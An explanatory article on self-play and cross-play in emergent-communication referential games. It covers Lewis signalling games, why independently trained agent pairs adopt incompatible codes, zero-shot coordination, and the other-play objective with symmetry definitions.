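# Self-play and cross-play objectives for learning a communication protocol between two agents

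## The referential game and the two ways of scoring a protocol

A referential game is a cooperative game for two players, a sender and a receiver. The sender sees a target, such as one picture out of several, and sends a message. The receiver sees the message and has to pick out the target. Both players score if the pick is right. Machine learning researchers use the game to study how two artificial agents can develop a code that nobody designed. The messages start out meaningless and acquire meaning only as the agents adjust to each other. Researchers can then test the agents with the partners they trained with or with other partners. The two scores can differ by almost the full range of the scale, and much of the research tries to explain or close that gap.

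### Lewis's signalling game

The game comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose book *Convention* (1969) defended the idea that signs can have their meaning by convention even if nobody ever met to agree on it. *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) describes his model as one in which the sender can perceive the state of the world but can only produce signs, while the receiver can perceive only the signs but can act. The sender follows a rule from states to signs, and the receiver follows a rule from signs to acts. Together, the two rules map states to acts, and the payoffs depend only on that mapping.

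Lewis's example is the lantern signal of the American Revolution. The sexton of the Old North Church in Boston knows whether the British are coming by land or by sea. Paul Revere, who has to organise the defence, sees only the lanterns in the belfry. "One if by land, two if by sea" works, and so does the reverse. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, give the payoffs, which are the same for both men:

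| | Revere: one means land, two means sea | Revere: one means sea, two means land |
|---|---|---|
| Sexton: one for land, two for sea | 1 | 0 |
| Sexton: one for sea, two for land | 0 | 1 |

Each matching pair of rules is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither man can do better by changing only his own rule. Lewis's definition of a convention requires that a second solution exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), a regularity is a convention only if people would also have been content with some incompatible regularity, had nearly everyone else followed it.

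An equilibrium can be useless as a code. Suppose the sexton hangs one lantern whatever he sees. The lantern then carries no information, so Revere's best reply is whatever defence is safest overall, and neither man can do better by changing only his own rule. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium. A learning procedure that improves each agent against the other can get stuck there.

Lewis assumed that the players are rational and have many beliefs about each other. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later showed that neither assumption is necessary. Planer and Godfrey-Smith explain that any process that keeps successful behaviour and drops unsuccessful behaviour, including trial-and-error learning, can stabilise such a code.

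### The game with neural networks

In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) built a version of Lewis's game for neural networks. Each round used two images from a collection covering 463 everyday concepts, such as cat and apple. The sender network received both images, always with the target first, and sent one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The receiver network received the symbol and the two images in random order, then chose an image. Both networks received a reward of 1 if the receiver chose the target and 0 if not. They shared no weights, and this reward was their only feedback. The training method, Reinforce, makes rewarded choices more likely.

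After 50,000 training iterations, the pairs succeeded in 99 or 100% of test games, where blind guessing would get 50%, but they used very different codes. One sender design used as many as 58 of the 100 available symbols and another used two, yet their success rates differed by only one percentage point. We can therefore tell from a high score that a pair has a working code, but very little about which code it is.

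In a later version of the game, from *Drawing with Strangers* (Kim, 2026), the sender sees only the target and sends a drawing made of strokes. The receiver chooses from a candidate set containing the target and several distractors, normally nine. The sender and receiver see different pictures of the same kind of thing, so the receiver cannot identify the target by matching pixels.

### Notation

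Let g be the target, which comes up with probability p(g), and m the message. The sender's rule is π1(m|g), the probability of sending m when the target is g. The receiver's rule is π2(g|m), the probability of guessing g on receiving m. (If the receiver also sees a candidate set, its rule depends on that too.) A protocol is the pair of rules. With a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise, its expected joint score is

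J(π1, π2) = Σ p(g) · π1(m|g) · π2(g|m),

summed over all targets and messages. This is just the probability that the receiver identifies the target. "One if by land, two if by sea", read as intended, gives J = 1.

In a training run, two agents start with randomly set networks, play many rounds while both are adjusted, and end with one protocol. The seed is the run's random starting point, so the same algorithm with two seeds yields two separately trained pairs. A learning rule is the procedure that takes a game and returns a protocol, possibly a different one on each run. The channel is free, or "cheap talk", if messages affect the reward and the course of the game only through how the receiver interprets them. The lanterns are a free channel.

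Many formulas in the field assume a more general framework, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which describes a team task that unfolds in steps. At each step, each agent gets a private observation that may reveal only part of the world's state, then chooses an action. The state and the actions determine the reward, which all agents share, and the probabilities of the next state. "Decentralised" means that each agent must choose using only its own past observations and actions. In this framework, J is the expected total reward over an episode, and some authors give later rewards less weight.

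The referential game is a very short Dec-POMDP. The state contains the target. The sender observes the target and acts by sending a message, and the receiver observes the message and acts by guessing. The agents are restricted to private information when they play, but they may share much more during training. In *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) let the sender and receiver exchange arbitrary information during training, including the gradients that update their networks, but not at test time.

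### Self-play and cross-play

The self-play score is J(π1, π2) with both agents from the same run. Self-play training tries to maximize this score over pairs of rules. Usually many pairs reach the maximum, because relabeling the symbols in the same way for both agents leaves the score unchanged when the choice of symbol doesn't itself affect the score.

The cross-play score is J(π1, π2′), where π1 is the sender from one run and π2′ is the receiver from another. The formula is the same as for self-play, but the two rules have not adjusted to each other. The other direction, J(π1′, π2), can give a different score. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) averages the two directions into one score, while Kim evaluates each direction separately before averaging over whole groups of agents. Hayler and colleagues also extend the idea to language models that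 write a strategy for a game without training on that game, with each generated strategy taking the place of a training run.

A self-play score depends on a single protocol, while a cross-play score also depends on the protocol that another training run happened to produce. The cross-play objective is therefore defined for a learning rule, as the expected cross-play score E[J(π1, π2′)] of two protocols that the rule produces independently. It ranks training methods, and researchers more often measure it than train on it directly.

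The partner may also come from a different learning algorithm. In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) distinguish cross-play within one algorithm, where only the seeds differ, from cross-play between algorithms. They note that agents that do well with partners trained by the same algorithm may still fail with partners trained by another, and that the results of cross-play between algorithms depend on which ones the tester happened to include.

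Some papers use "self-play" for one agent playing both roles by itself. In *VQEL* (Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an agent first invents messages and decodes them internally, which is called self-play, and then trains with a partner, which is called mutual play. *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) keeps the same terms. Mutual play, in which a sender and a receiver train on their joint success, is close to what the cross-play literature calls self-play. The finding that training alone helps an agent when it then trains with a partner is therefore no evidence that joint training prepares agents for partners they have not trained with. From here on, self-play means the joint training and scoring of a pair.

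### Reading a cross-play matrix

Give the sexton a third lantern, so that he has three signals for two equally likely routes, and suppose that three training runs end with these protocols:

| Run | Sender's signal for land | Sender's signal for sea | Receiver's reading of one, two, three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | one | two | land, sea, sea |
| B | one | three | land, land, sea |
| C | two | one | sea, land, land |

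Pairing every sender with every receiver gives the cross-play matrix:

| | Receiver A | Receiver B | Receiver C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sender B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sender C | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores, which are all perfect. The other six cells hold the cross-play scores, and their mean is one third. A receiver that ignored the lanterns and guessed would be right half the time, so using the wrong code is worse on average than guessing.

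The matrix is not symmetric. Sender B does perfectly with receiver A, but sender A succeeds only half the time with receiver B, because each sender leaves one signal unused. Sender A never hangs three lanterns, so receiver A's reading of three was not shaped by training, and it happens to match how sender B uses that signal. Sender B never hangs two, so receiver B's reading of two is also accidental, but it does not match how sender A uses it. The mean of one third does not show this asymmetry, or that A and B have nearly compatible codes while C is the outlier.

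*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses such matrices for the cooperative card game Hanabi, with twelve agents for each training method. Agents trained with one method averaged 23.97 points out of 25 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. They differed in network design as well as seed, so the seeds alone do not explain the low cross-play score.

### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

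Hu and colleagues also wanted to know which learning rule several designers should all adopt if each builds an agent for games they do not yet know, and they cannot coordinate on the strategies their agents will use. This problem is called zero-shot coordination. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) describe the test in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Each designer trains a complete team with the recommended rule and keeps only one agent, and these agents then play one episode together. In a referential game, one designer would keep a sender and another a receiver.

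What cross-play measures depends on what the designers may agree on beforehand. If they could share their program and its seed, every run would produce the same protocol, and the cross-play score would equal the self-play score even though nobody had solved the coordination problem. Treutlein and colleagues therefore propose that designers may share high-level ideas for an algorithm, but not seeds, parameters or code. They offer this rule as an informal starting point, and it is hard to say exactly what counts as a high-level idea. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) deliberately allow more. They give their agents shared conventions in ordinary language, because human players also agree on conventions without having trained together.

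An older problem, ad hoc teamwork, sounds almost the same. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), Stone, Kaminka and colleagues described it as the challenge of building one agent that works well with teammates it has never met. In their test, the tester draws a competent team from a pool of potential teammates, replaces one member with the new agent and records the score. The new agent's designer knows the pool but not which members will be drawn, and cannot change them.

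Suppose that 70% of the Reveres in such a pool read one lantern as land and two as sea, and the rest do the reverse. The best sexton for that pool follows the majority and succeeds 70% of the time. In zero-shot coordination, the designer has no such pool or percentages to work from. The other designers use the same recommended rule to produce their agents, so changing the rule would also change the partners. Hu and colleagues add that agents in ad hoc teamwork typically learn about their teammates as they play, whereas agents in pure zero-shot coordination have no time to update their trained policy.

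### New partners and new targets

In this field, "generalisation" often refers to something other than success with new partners. Lazaridou and colleagues wanted a language "portable to new situations and to new communication partners", which are separate achievements. Kim observes that most work on generalisation in emergent communication has tested new inputs or the structure of the messages, and that success with new partners has received much less attention.

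Samiei and colleagues (2026) studied how agents handle new inputs. They trained agents on images of single objects, and accuracy fell on test images with two objects, where a message such as "red square" may no longer single out the target. Their remedy lets the sender revise its message before sending it but leaves the receiver unchanged, so the sender keeps the same partner throughout.

A pair of agents can pass either test and fail the other. A sender whose first symbol names a colour and whose second names a shape can describe a blue triangle to its usual partner even if neither agent saw one in training. A receiver from another run, which learned to match the same symbols to different colours, will misread that message, and will also misread messages about familiar objects such as a red square. Agents from two runs that had memorised the same list of names would understand each other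 on every item in the list but fail on any item outside it.

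## A free channel with interchangeable messages

Suppose that all messages carry the same penalty, if any, that the sender can use any message for any target, and that no message resembles one target more than another. The two agents can then build a perfect code in many ways, all with the same joint score. This case can be solved by hand, and the solution shows why a pair ends up with one code rather than another and how well agents from two such pairs should score, on average, when they are first paired with each other.

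### What self-play optimises

Instead of paying 1 for a correct guess, many experiments pay log π2(g|m), the logarithm of the probability that the receiver gave to the true target. This reward is 0 if the receiver was certain and right, and it falls without limit as that probability approaches 0. Its expected value is

L(π1, π2) = Σ p(g) · π1(m|g) · log π2(g|m),

summed over all targets and messages. Now hold the sender fixed and ask which receiver does best. By Bayes' rule, the probability of target g once message m has arrived is

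P(g|m) = p(g) · π1(m|g) / Σ p(g′) · π1(m|g′),

where the sum runs over all targets g′. For a given message, the receiver's expected reward is Σ P(g|m) · log π2(g|m), and a sum of this form is greatest when the two distributions are equal. The best receiver therefore reports exactly the Bayesian posterior, as Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, show. With that receiver in place, the reward becomes

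L = −H(G|M) = I(G;M) − H(G).

Here H(G), the entropy, is the uncertainty about the target before the message, H(G|M) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, and I(G;M), the mutual information, is the difference. The game fixes how often each target comes up, so H(G) is constant. Bullard, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations*, use the same identity to argue that learning a protocol means reducing H(G|M). H(G|M) reaches zero when every message in use stands for a single target.

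Suppose the sender now sends σ(m) wherever it used to send m, where σ is a permutation of the messages. The pair (g, σ(m)) now has the probability that (g, m) had before, so I(G;M) is a sum of the same terms in a different order. Its value does not change, so a code and any relabelled version of it score the same under the objective.

With the simpler reward of 1 or 0, the best receiver names the most likely target instead of reporting probabilities. The score is the sum over messages m of the largest value of p(g) · π1(m|g) over targets g. Permuting the messages also leaves this score unchanged. If there are at least as many messages as targets, the same codes are best under both rewards.

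During training, the receiver usually lags behind the sender. Rita and colleagues split the loss, −L, into two parts:

−L = H(G|M) + the average divergence of π2(·|m) from P(·|m).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the receiver's interpretation of a message is from the correct posterior. The receiver can reduce only this part of the loss, but the sender can reduce both parts. Training therefore encourages the sender to use messages in ways that its current receiver already interprets correctly.

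The same split applies to cross-play. H(G|M) depends only on the sender, so it stays the same when a receiver from another run takes over, and any change in the loss comes from the divergence. The messages carry as much information as before, but the new receiver applies the wrong posterior. It could learn the right one by training on the sender's messages. Rita and colleagues train a fresh receiver this way, with the sender frozen, to estimate H(G|M), but zero-shot coordination doesn't allow such training.

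Two agents that take turns as sender can end up with a different code in each direction. In *Self-play for Data Efficient Language Acquisition*, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) trained pairs of agents to describe objects by colour, style and shape, and let each agent also practise both roles alone. Pairs using the best design identified 99.4% of test objects in the roles they had trained in and 98.8% with the roles swapped. Yet the same word referred to different attributes depending on which agent was speaking, and the score did not penalise this.

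### Two targets and two messages

The lantern game with equally likely routes is the smallest interesting case. It has two targets, two messages and two perfect codes, which *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) calls signalling systems. Two numbers are enough to describe how a pair plays it:

a = P(m1|g1) − P(m1|g2)

b = P(g1|m1) − P(g1|m2)

The first measures how much the sender's message depends on the target, and the second how much the receiver's guess depends on the message. Both lie between −1 and 1. To get the success rate, write s and t for the two sender probabilities and u and v for the two receiver probabilities, in the order above:

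J = ½[su + (1 − s)v + t(1 − u) + (1 − t)(1 − v)] = ½[1 + (s − t)(u − v)] = (1 + ab)/2.

The perfect codes are a = b = 1 and a = b = −1. If a = 1 and b = −1, the agents follow opposite codes and every guess is wrong.

The gradients are ∂J/∂a = b/2 and ∂J/∂b = a/2, so the sender's gain from changing its rule depends on how strongly the receiver responds to the messages, and vice versa. At a = b = 0, the messages carry no information and the receiver does not respond to them, so both gradients vanish. This point is a saddle because the score rises if a and b move away from zero with the same sign and falls if they move away with opposite signs.

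Suppose that both agents adjust their probabilities directly, at the same speed, by following the gradient. Then a changes in proportion to b, and b in proportion to a. Until a probability reaches 0 or 1, the sum a + b grows exponentially while the difference a − b shrinks, so the sign of a + b at the start decides which code wins:

| Start | Initial score | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.10, b = −0.04 | 0.498 | a = b = 1 |
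| a = 0.04, b = −0.10 | 0.498 | a = b = −1 |

Both runs begin just below chance because the receiver's initial interpretation of the messages slightly mismatches the sender's use of them. In the first run, the sender's initial bias is stronger, and the receiver changes to match it. In the second, the sender changes to match the receiver. Training a neural network adjusts weights rather than probabilities, which can change the shape of the boundary between starting points that lead to one code and those that lead to the other. But swapping the two messages turns one code into the other, so if the random initialization treats the messages alike, runs end in each code half the time.

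Once the pair has reached a = b = 1, gradient ascent won't move it to the other code, a = b = −1, because every gradual path there lowers the score. If only the sender changes, the score is (1 + a)/2, which falls steadily from 1 to 0 as a moves from 1 to −1. The same holds for the receiver. If both agents change gradually, a and b must each pass through zero, and the score is ½ whenever either is zero. The pair would lose everything it gains from communicating before it could benefit from the other code.

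In larger games, a sender that wants to exchange two messages must change its messages for two targets at once, and the receiver must adjust to match. Bullard and colleagues attribute lock-in to a message's meaning depending on the sender's entire policy. A pair locked into a perfect code still communicates perfectly, but a receiver from another run has the same code only half the time and the opposite code otherwise. The expected cross-play score is therefore ½, no better than guessing.

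### K targets and K messages

With K equally likely targets and K messages, a perfect code gives each target its own message. The first target can take any of the K messages, the next any of the remaining K − 1, and so on, so there are K! perfect codes: 6 for three targets and 3,628,800 for ten. Each has a self-play score of 1.

A sender with one code and a receiver with another succeed on exactly the targets to which both codes assign the same message. If every code is equally likely, the codes agree on any given target with probability 1/K, so the expected cross-play score is 1/K. The pair succeeds on one of the K targets on average, because a random permutation has one fixed point on average.

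For K = 3, we can write each code as the messages it uses for targets 1, 2 and 3, so that code 231 uses message 2 for target 1, message 3 for target 2 and message 1 for target 3. The pairwise scores are:

| | 123 | 231 | 312 | 132 | 213 | 321 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 231 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 312 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 132 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
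| 213 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 321 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row averages 1/3, but a third of the pairings fail on every target and only one in six succeeds on all of them. With ten targets, about 37% of pairings fail on every target and another 37% succeed on just one.

This calculation assumes that all codes are equally likely. In support of this assumption, Bullard and colleagues (2021) argue that a learning process that produces one optimal policy will produce each symmetric version of it equally often in later runs. That holds if neither the algorithm nor the random start favours any message. If runs share a bias, cross-play improves. In the two-message game, when a fraction q of runs ends with one code, the expected cross-play score is q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.5 for an even split and 0.68 for q = 0.8.

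More generally, let q(m|g) be the fraction of runs whose code uses m for g. The expected cross-play score is (1/K) · Σ q(m|g)², which is smallest when every q(m|g) equals 1/K. By default, learning rules spread their runs evenly over the codes, which gives them the lowest possible cross-play score among rules that always find a perfect code.

### When some targets are more common

Unequal target frequencies don't help agents that have learned arbitrary codes, even though both agents know which targets to expect. The two codes still agree on each target with probability 1/K, so the expected score is Σ p(g)/K = 1/K. If three targets come up 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, two agents that have perfect codes but haven't trained together succeed a third of the time on average. A receiver that ignored the message and always guessed the most common target would succeed half the time.

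Averaged over all the runs that might have produced the sender, each message is equally likely whatever the target. A message from an unknown sender therefore carries no information about the target, and a receiver can do no better than its best guess without the message. A receiver that applies its own code does worse, because it guesses rare targets as often as common ones.

Bullard and colleagues measured this in 2020 with five targets, ten messages and no message costs. The target frequencies followed a Zipf distribution, in which a few items account for most occurrences. The most common target appeared 44% of the time. Five independently trained pairs averaged 0.97 in self-play but only 0.15 in cross-play, with a spread of 0.12.

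The formula doesn't apply exactly, because each sender can leave half of the messages unused. But if receivers interpret the unused messages at random, the expected score is still 1/5, which is consistent with the measurement. Bullard and colleagues later trained agents to do well on average over relabellings, but even these agents reached only 0.27 on a free channel with the same frequencies.

### Self-play runs that settle on different codes

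Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker, but it fails here. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, point out that in two-player games where the players' payoffs always add up to the same constant, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player the value of the game against any opponent. Coordination games such as the lantern signal have no such guarantee.

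Their toy version of Hanabi shows this in its simplest form. Chance deals hand A or hand B with equal probability, and only player 1 sees it. Player 1 then signals with one of two actions. Players 2 and 3 each choose a or b, and all three players score 1 if both choices match the hand and 0 otherwise. This is the two-message game with a second receiver.

MacQueen and Wright ran self-play 30 times from different random starts, using counterfactual regret minimisation, an algorithm that shifts play towards actions that would have done better in earlier rounds. After 10,000 iterations, some runs had settled on one convention and some on the other. The most any player lost by switching from its training partners to partners from other runs was about 1, the full range of the score.

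That figure is a maximum, so it shows that complete failures occur but not how often. If the runs had split evenly and each player came from a different run, all three would share a convention a quarter of the time, which is less often than in the two-player game because a second receiver must also match.

In a much larger experiment, Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, trained a simulated aircraft that sees which of four sectors contains a goal and a ground vehicle that has to drive there. At each decision, the aircraft could send one of four symbols. Twenty-five runs averaged 0.980 in self-play, while the 600 pairings of agents from different runs averaged 0.144. A scripted controller that received no messages reached 0.242, so here too messages from an agent trained in a different run were worse than no messages.

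The best relabelling that Chauhan and Bera found closed only about 17% of the gap, and a shuffled control, which should have destroyed any real correspondence, closed about 9%. If the runs had differed only in the names of their symbols, the right relabelling would have restored the score. The messages mixed the goal's sector with the direction in which the vehicle should steer, so two runs may have differed in what information they sent as well as in how they labelled it. The K! codes of the one-step game probably understate how many ways separately trained agents can diverge when they exchange messages over many steps.

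### Many perfect codes or a poor one

Sometimes training fails to find a good code at all. This is a failure of optimisation, and it already shows in the self-play score.

In the two-target game with equal frequencies, the point without communication is an unstable saddle. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain how it can become stable when one guess is best without any message. Suppose that g1 comes up 70% of the time, and that the sender uses m2 for 40% of g1 rounds and 60% of g2 rounds. When m2 arrives, g1 is still the likelier target, by 0.28 to 0.18. A receiver that wants to be right as often as possible therefore guesses g1 whatever it receives. The sender's choice then has no effect on the reward, so the sender has nothing to learn from, and the pair can stay at 0.7. (With the logarithmic reward,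 the best receiver would at least shift its probabilities a little, which would give the sender something to work with.)

Eccles and colleagues add a reward for senders whose messages depend on what they see and another for receivers whose actions depend on the messages. These rewards can help a pair find a code. Both stay the same if we permute the messages for both agents, so they don't affect which code the pair finds.

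Other runs stop at a code that is only partly informative. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) studies simple learners that choose each option in proportion to its past successes. Earlier work had proved that such learners always reach a one-to-one code when there are two targets and two messages. The 2011 paper shows that in larger games they have a positive probability of settling on a code in which one target has two messages while two other targets share one. With three targets, such a code succeeds two thirds of the time. *Dynamics in atomic signaling games* (2013) describes a similar result for replicator dynamics, a model in which successful strategies spread through a large population. Many starting points lead to stable states that do not maximise communication.

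Chauhan and Bera found a failure of optimisation in another of their tasks, where two robot arms move an object and only one can observe the target. A hand-designed code with four symbols succeeded 93.6% of the time. Learned senders with the same four symbols succeeded 56.2% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 49.4% success rate without communication. Success rose to 85.7% when training started from the networks of a run that had used the hand-designed code, so that the receiver had already learned to use messages. Those agents also inherited movement skills and had twice as much training, so the receiver alone may not account for the whole gain. Still, the result shows that the learned channel could carry a useful code and that training from scratch often failed to find one.

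Both kinds of failure can occur in the same set of runs. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), independent runs of one learning method ended in many different local optima, most of them hard to escape, and runs with similar final scores could have learned very different conventions. To separate the two causes, Bullard and colleagues kept only the best tenth of their self-play runs in a game with costly messages. This closed the gap between self-play and cross-play when a single code was optimal, but not when several were equally good. On a free channel, the same filter can remove poor codes, but the remaining runs may still use different codes from among the K! perfect ones.

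Better optimisation alone doesn't raise the expected cross-play score. If the learning rule treats all messages alike, a message from a sender trained in another run is independent of the target, and so is any guess based on it. With K equally likely targets, the guess is right with probability 1/K, whether the two runs found perfect codes, poor ones or none. When targets are not equally likely, better optimisation can lower the expected cross-play score. For example, if one of two targets occurs 70% of the time, two pairs that always guess it score 0.7 in both self-play and cross-play. If training improves until both pairs have perfect codes, self-play rises to 1 and expected cross-play falls to 0.5.

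## The lever game and training against relabelled partners

Better self-play training can't make a pair's code match a stranger's, so a designer who wants agents to succeed with strangers has to change the objective. Researchers use several alternatives, all built on the score J. They differ in what the designer chooses and what the designer assumes about the partner.

### Four objectives in one notation

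| Objective | What the designer maximises | What the designer chooses | Where the partner comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | J(π1, π2) | a protocol | the same training run |
| Best response | E[J(π1, π2)], with π2 from a population D | one agent | a population that the designer knows |
| Other-play | E[J(π1, φ(π2))], with φ a random symmetry | a protocol | the same protocol, relabelled at random |
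| Expected cross-play | E[J(π1, π2′)], with both protocols from a learning rule L | a learning rule | another run of the same rule |

A symmetry is a way of renaming parts of a game that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two messages that can be sent without penalty. The formal definition comes below.

In self-play, the designer chooses both agents, so neither has an unknown partner. A best response takes the partners' behaviour as given, which suits ad hoc teamwork. Designers rarely have access to the real partners, so they usually simulate some. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) describes the common approach, which is to train a diverse pool of partners and then train one agent to maximise its average reward with the pool. How well the agent performs with new partners depends on how closely the pool resembles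 them.

Other-play assumes much more about the partner, namely that it has learned the same protocol but may have named the game's interchangeable parts differently.

Expected cross-play requires only that the partner's designer used the same learning rule, and places no direct restriction on the partner's protocol. When the runs are independent, both directions of pairing have the same expected value, so one is enough here.

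A designer can estimate this score by running the rule several times, but training on the estimate is risky because runs adjusted to one another become one large team with a shared code that another designer's team may not know. The coding agents of Chirra and colleagues avoid this by using only self-play feedback to refine their strategies, even though their goal is to coordinate with strangers.

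### Why designers may not share labels

Without some restriction, expected cross-play is trivial to maximise. For the two-message game, the designers could agree on the rule "always return the code that uses message 1 for target 1 and message 2 for target 2", which has an expected cross-play score of 1. They could also share a program and its seed, which would work even for a game they don't yet know.

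Hu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the designers have no common labels for states, actions and observations. Treutlein and colleagues formalized this assumption as the label-free coordination game. Each designer receives a copy of the same game with randomly assigned labels and trains a team on that copy. The tester then translates the policies back into the original game and pairs agents from different designers. The agreed rule "message 1 for target 1" produces one code in half the copies and the opposite code in the other half, so it scores ½. A shared seed doesn't help, because the same program runs on differently labelled games.

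In most experiments the runs share labels because they all use the same simulator. Cross-play between seeds is still a reasonable substitute for the label-free test, provided the algorithm has no hidden bias toward particular labels.

Agents trained from different seeds of one program share all its other details, which agents from independent designers would not. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked whether this matters for other-play. They varied details such as the learning-rate schedule, the initial weights and the number of network layers, and kept the 11 implementations that did well enough in self-play. In the cooperative game Yokai, agents from the same implementation but different seeds averaged 4.89, and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85, a difference well within the statistical error. This supports the usual test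 of pairing agents from different seeds, but one team made all the variations, and separate teams might interpret the same description of an algorithm in ways that differ more.

### Ten levers

Hu and colleagues introduced other-play with a game that has no messages. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, both receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. When every lever is worth 1, they can only pull at random, so they match one time in ten. Now suppose one lever is worth 0.9 and the other nine are still worth 1.

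Self-play never picks the 0.9 lever, because a trained pair can agree on one of the nine levers that pay 1.0. The pair scores 1.0 in training, but agents from two different runs match with probability 1/9, for an expected score of about 0.11. Other-play picks the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that agents can identify without labels. The other nine are interchangeable, so an agent can't know which of them an unfamiliar partner will pull. Hu and colleagues trained 30 seeds with each objective. The other-play agents settled on the 0.9 lever both in training and with partners from other runs, while the self-play agents failed to coordinate outside their own pairs.

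This reasoning predates machine learning research on the problem. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008), in *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*, imagine that each player in an unfamiliar game gets advice from a different consultant. The consultants name the options arbitrarily, so they must treat interchangeable options alike. In one example, two players must choose the same object out of four. Three objects pay $12 each and the fourth pays $x. If both players choose at random among the first three, their expected payoff is $4, so the fourth object is the better recommendation whenever x is above 4. The corresponding threshold in the ten-lever game is 1/9, so other-play would choose the odd lever even if its reward were only 0.12.

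Choosing the odd lever only works if the partner does the same. The expected scores are:

| | Self-play partner from another run | Other-play partner from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | 0.11 | 0 |
| Other-play agent | 0 | 0.9 |

Treutlein and colleagues use the lever game to distinguish ad hoc teamwork from zero-shot coordination. In ad hoc teamwork with a population of self-play agents, the best response is to randomise over the nine levers that pay 1, while in zero-shot coordination the best rule for all designers to adopt leads to the lever that pays 0.9.

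If partners who don't use other-play are spread evenly over the other nine levers, pulling the 0.9 lever is the better choice once more than about 11% of partners pull it. With r as the share of partners who pull the 0.9 lever, pulling it earns 0.9r on average, and pulling any other lever earns (1 − r)/9. The first amount is larger when r exceeds 1/9.1.

A partner who pulls levers completely at random chooses the 0.9 lever 10% of the time, just below that threshold. Against such a partner, a lever that pays 1 earns 0.1 on average and the 0.9 lever earns 0.09. This small difference is why models of bounded reasoning from economics, such as k-level reasoning, fail here. They start with a player who acts at random and let each further level respond to the levels below. The first responder pulls one of the levers that pay 1, the next level follows it, and separate runs end on different levers.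 Hu and colleagues tried such methods in the card game Hanabi, as well as training a population of agents, and none produced agents that coordinated well across runs. They remark that this was unsurprising in hindsight, because all these methods must fail in the lever game.

Other-play does not always depend so heavily on the partner. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, use a game with three actions:

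| | Partner: 1 | Partner: 2 | Partner: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent: 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Agent: 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent: 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play pairs settle on action 1 or action 2 and score 2. Agents paired across runs score 2 or −2, averaging 0. The game resembles a problem described by Treutlein and colleagues, in which two robots about to collide can swerve left, swerve right or slow down. Other-play chooses action 3, which earns 1 whatever the partner does and is also the best response to a mixed population of self-play agents. The 0.9 lever, by contrast, earns a reward only if both agents pull it, so an agent that pulls it relies on its partner having reasoned the same way.

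### What counts as a symmetry

Formally, a symmetry φ is a set of one-to-one relabellings of a game's states s, actions a and observations o. It has to leave the rules of the game as they were:

P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a)

R(φ(s), φ(a)) = R(s, a)

O(φ(o) | φ(s), φ(a)) = O(o | s, a)

b(φ(s)) = b(s)

Here P gives the probability of the next state s′, R the reward, O the probability of the observations, and b the probability that the game starts in state s. Each action and observation is a joint one, covering both agents. Hu and colleagues state the first three conditions in notation suited to agents that share one set of actions. A sender and a receiver have different actions, so a referential game needs the version of Forkel and colleagues, which relabels each agent's actions and observations separately and adds the condition on the starting state. Treutlein and colleagues also allow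 the two agents to swap places.

Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves around a room with its goal in the centre. Mirroring the room leaves the task unchanged, as long as "left" and "right" swap too. In the lever game, the symmetries are the 9! = 362,880 ways of rearranging the nine levers with a reward of 1. The 0.9 lever stays fixed because moving it would change the rewards. The same rearrangement must apply to both agents, since otherwise a matching pair of choices would stop matching.

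A symmetry turns a policy into another policy through the rule

φ(π)(φ(a) | φ(τ)) = π(a | τ),

where τ is what the agent has observed and done so far. The new policy does in the relabelled game exactly what the old one did in the original.

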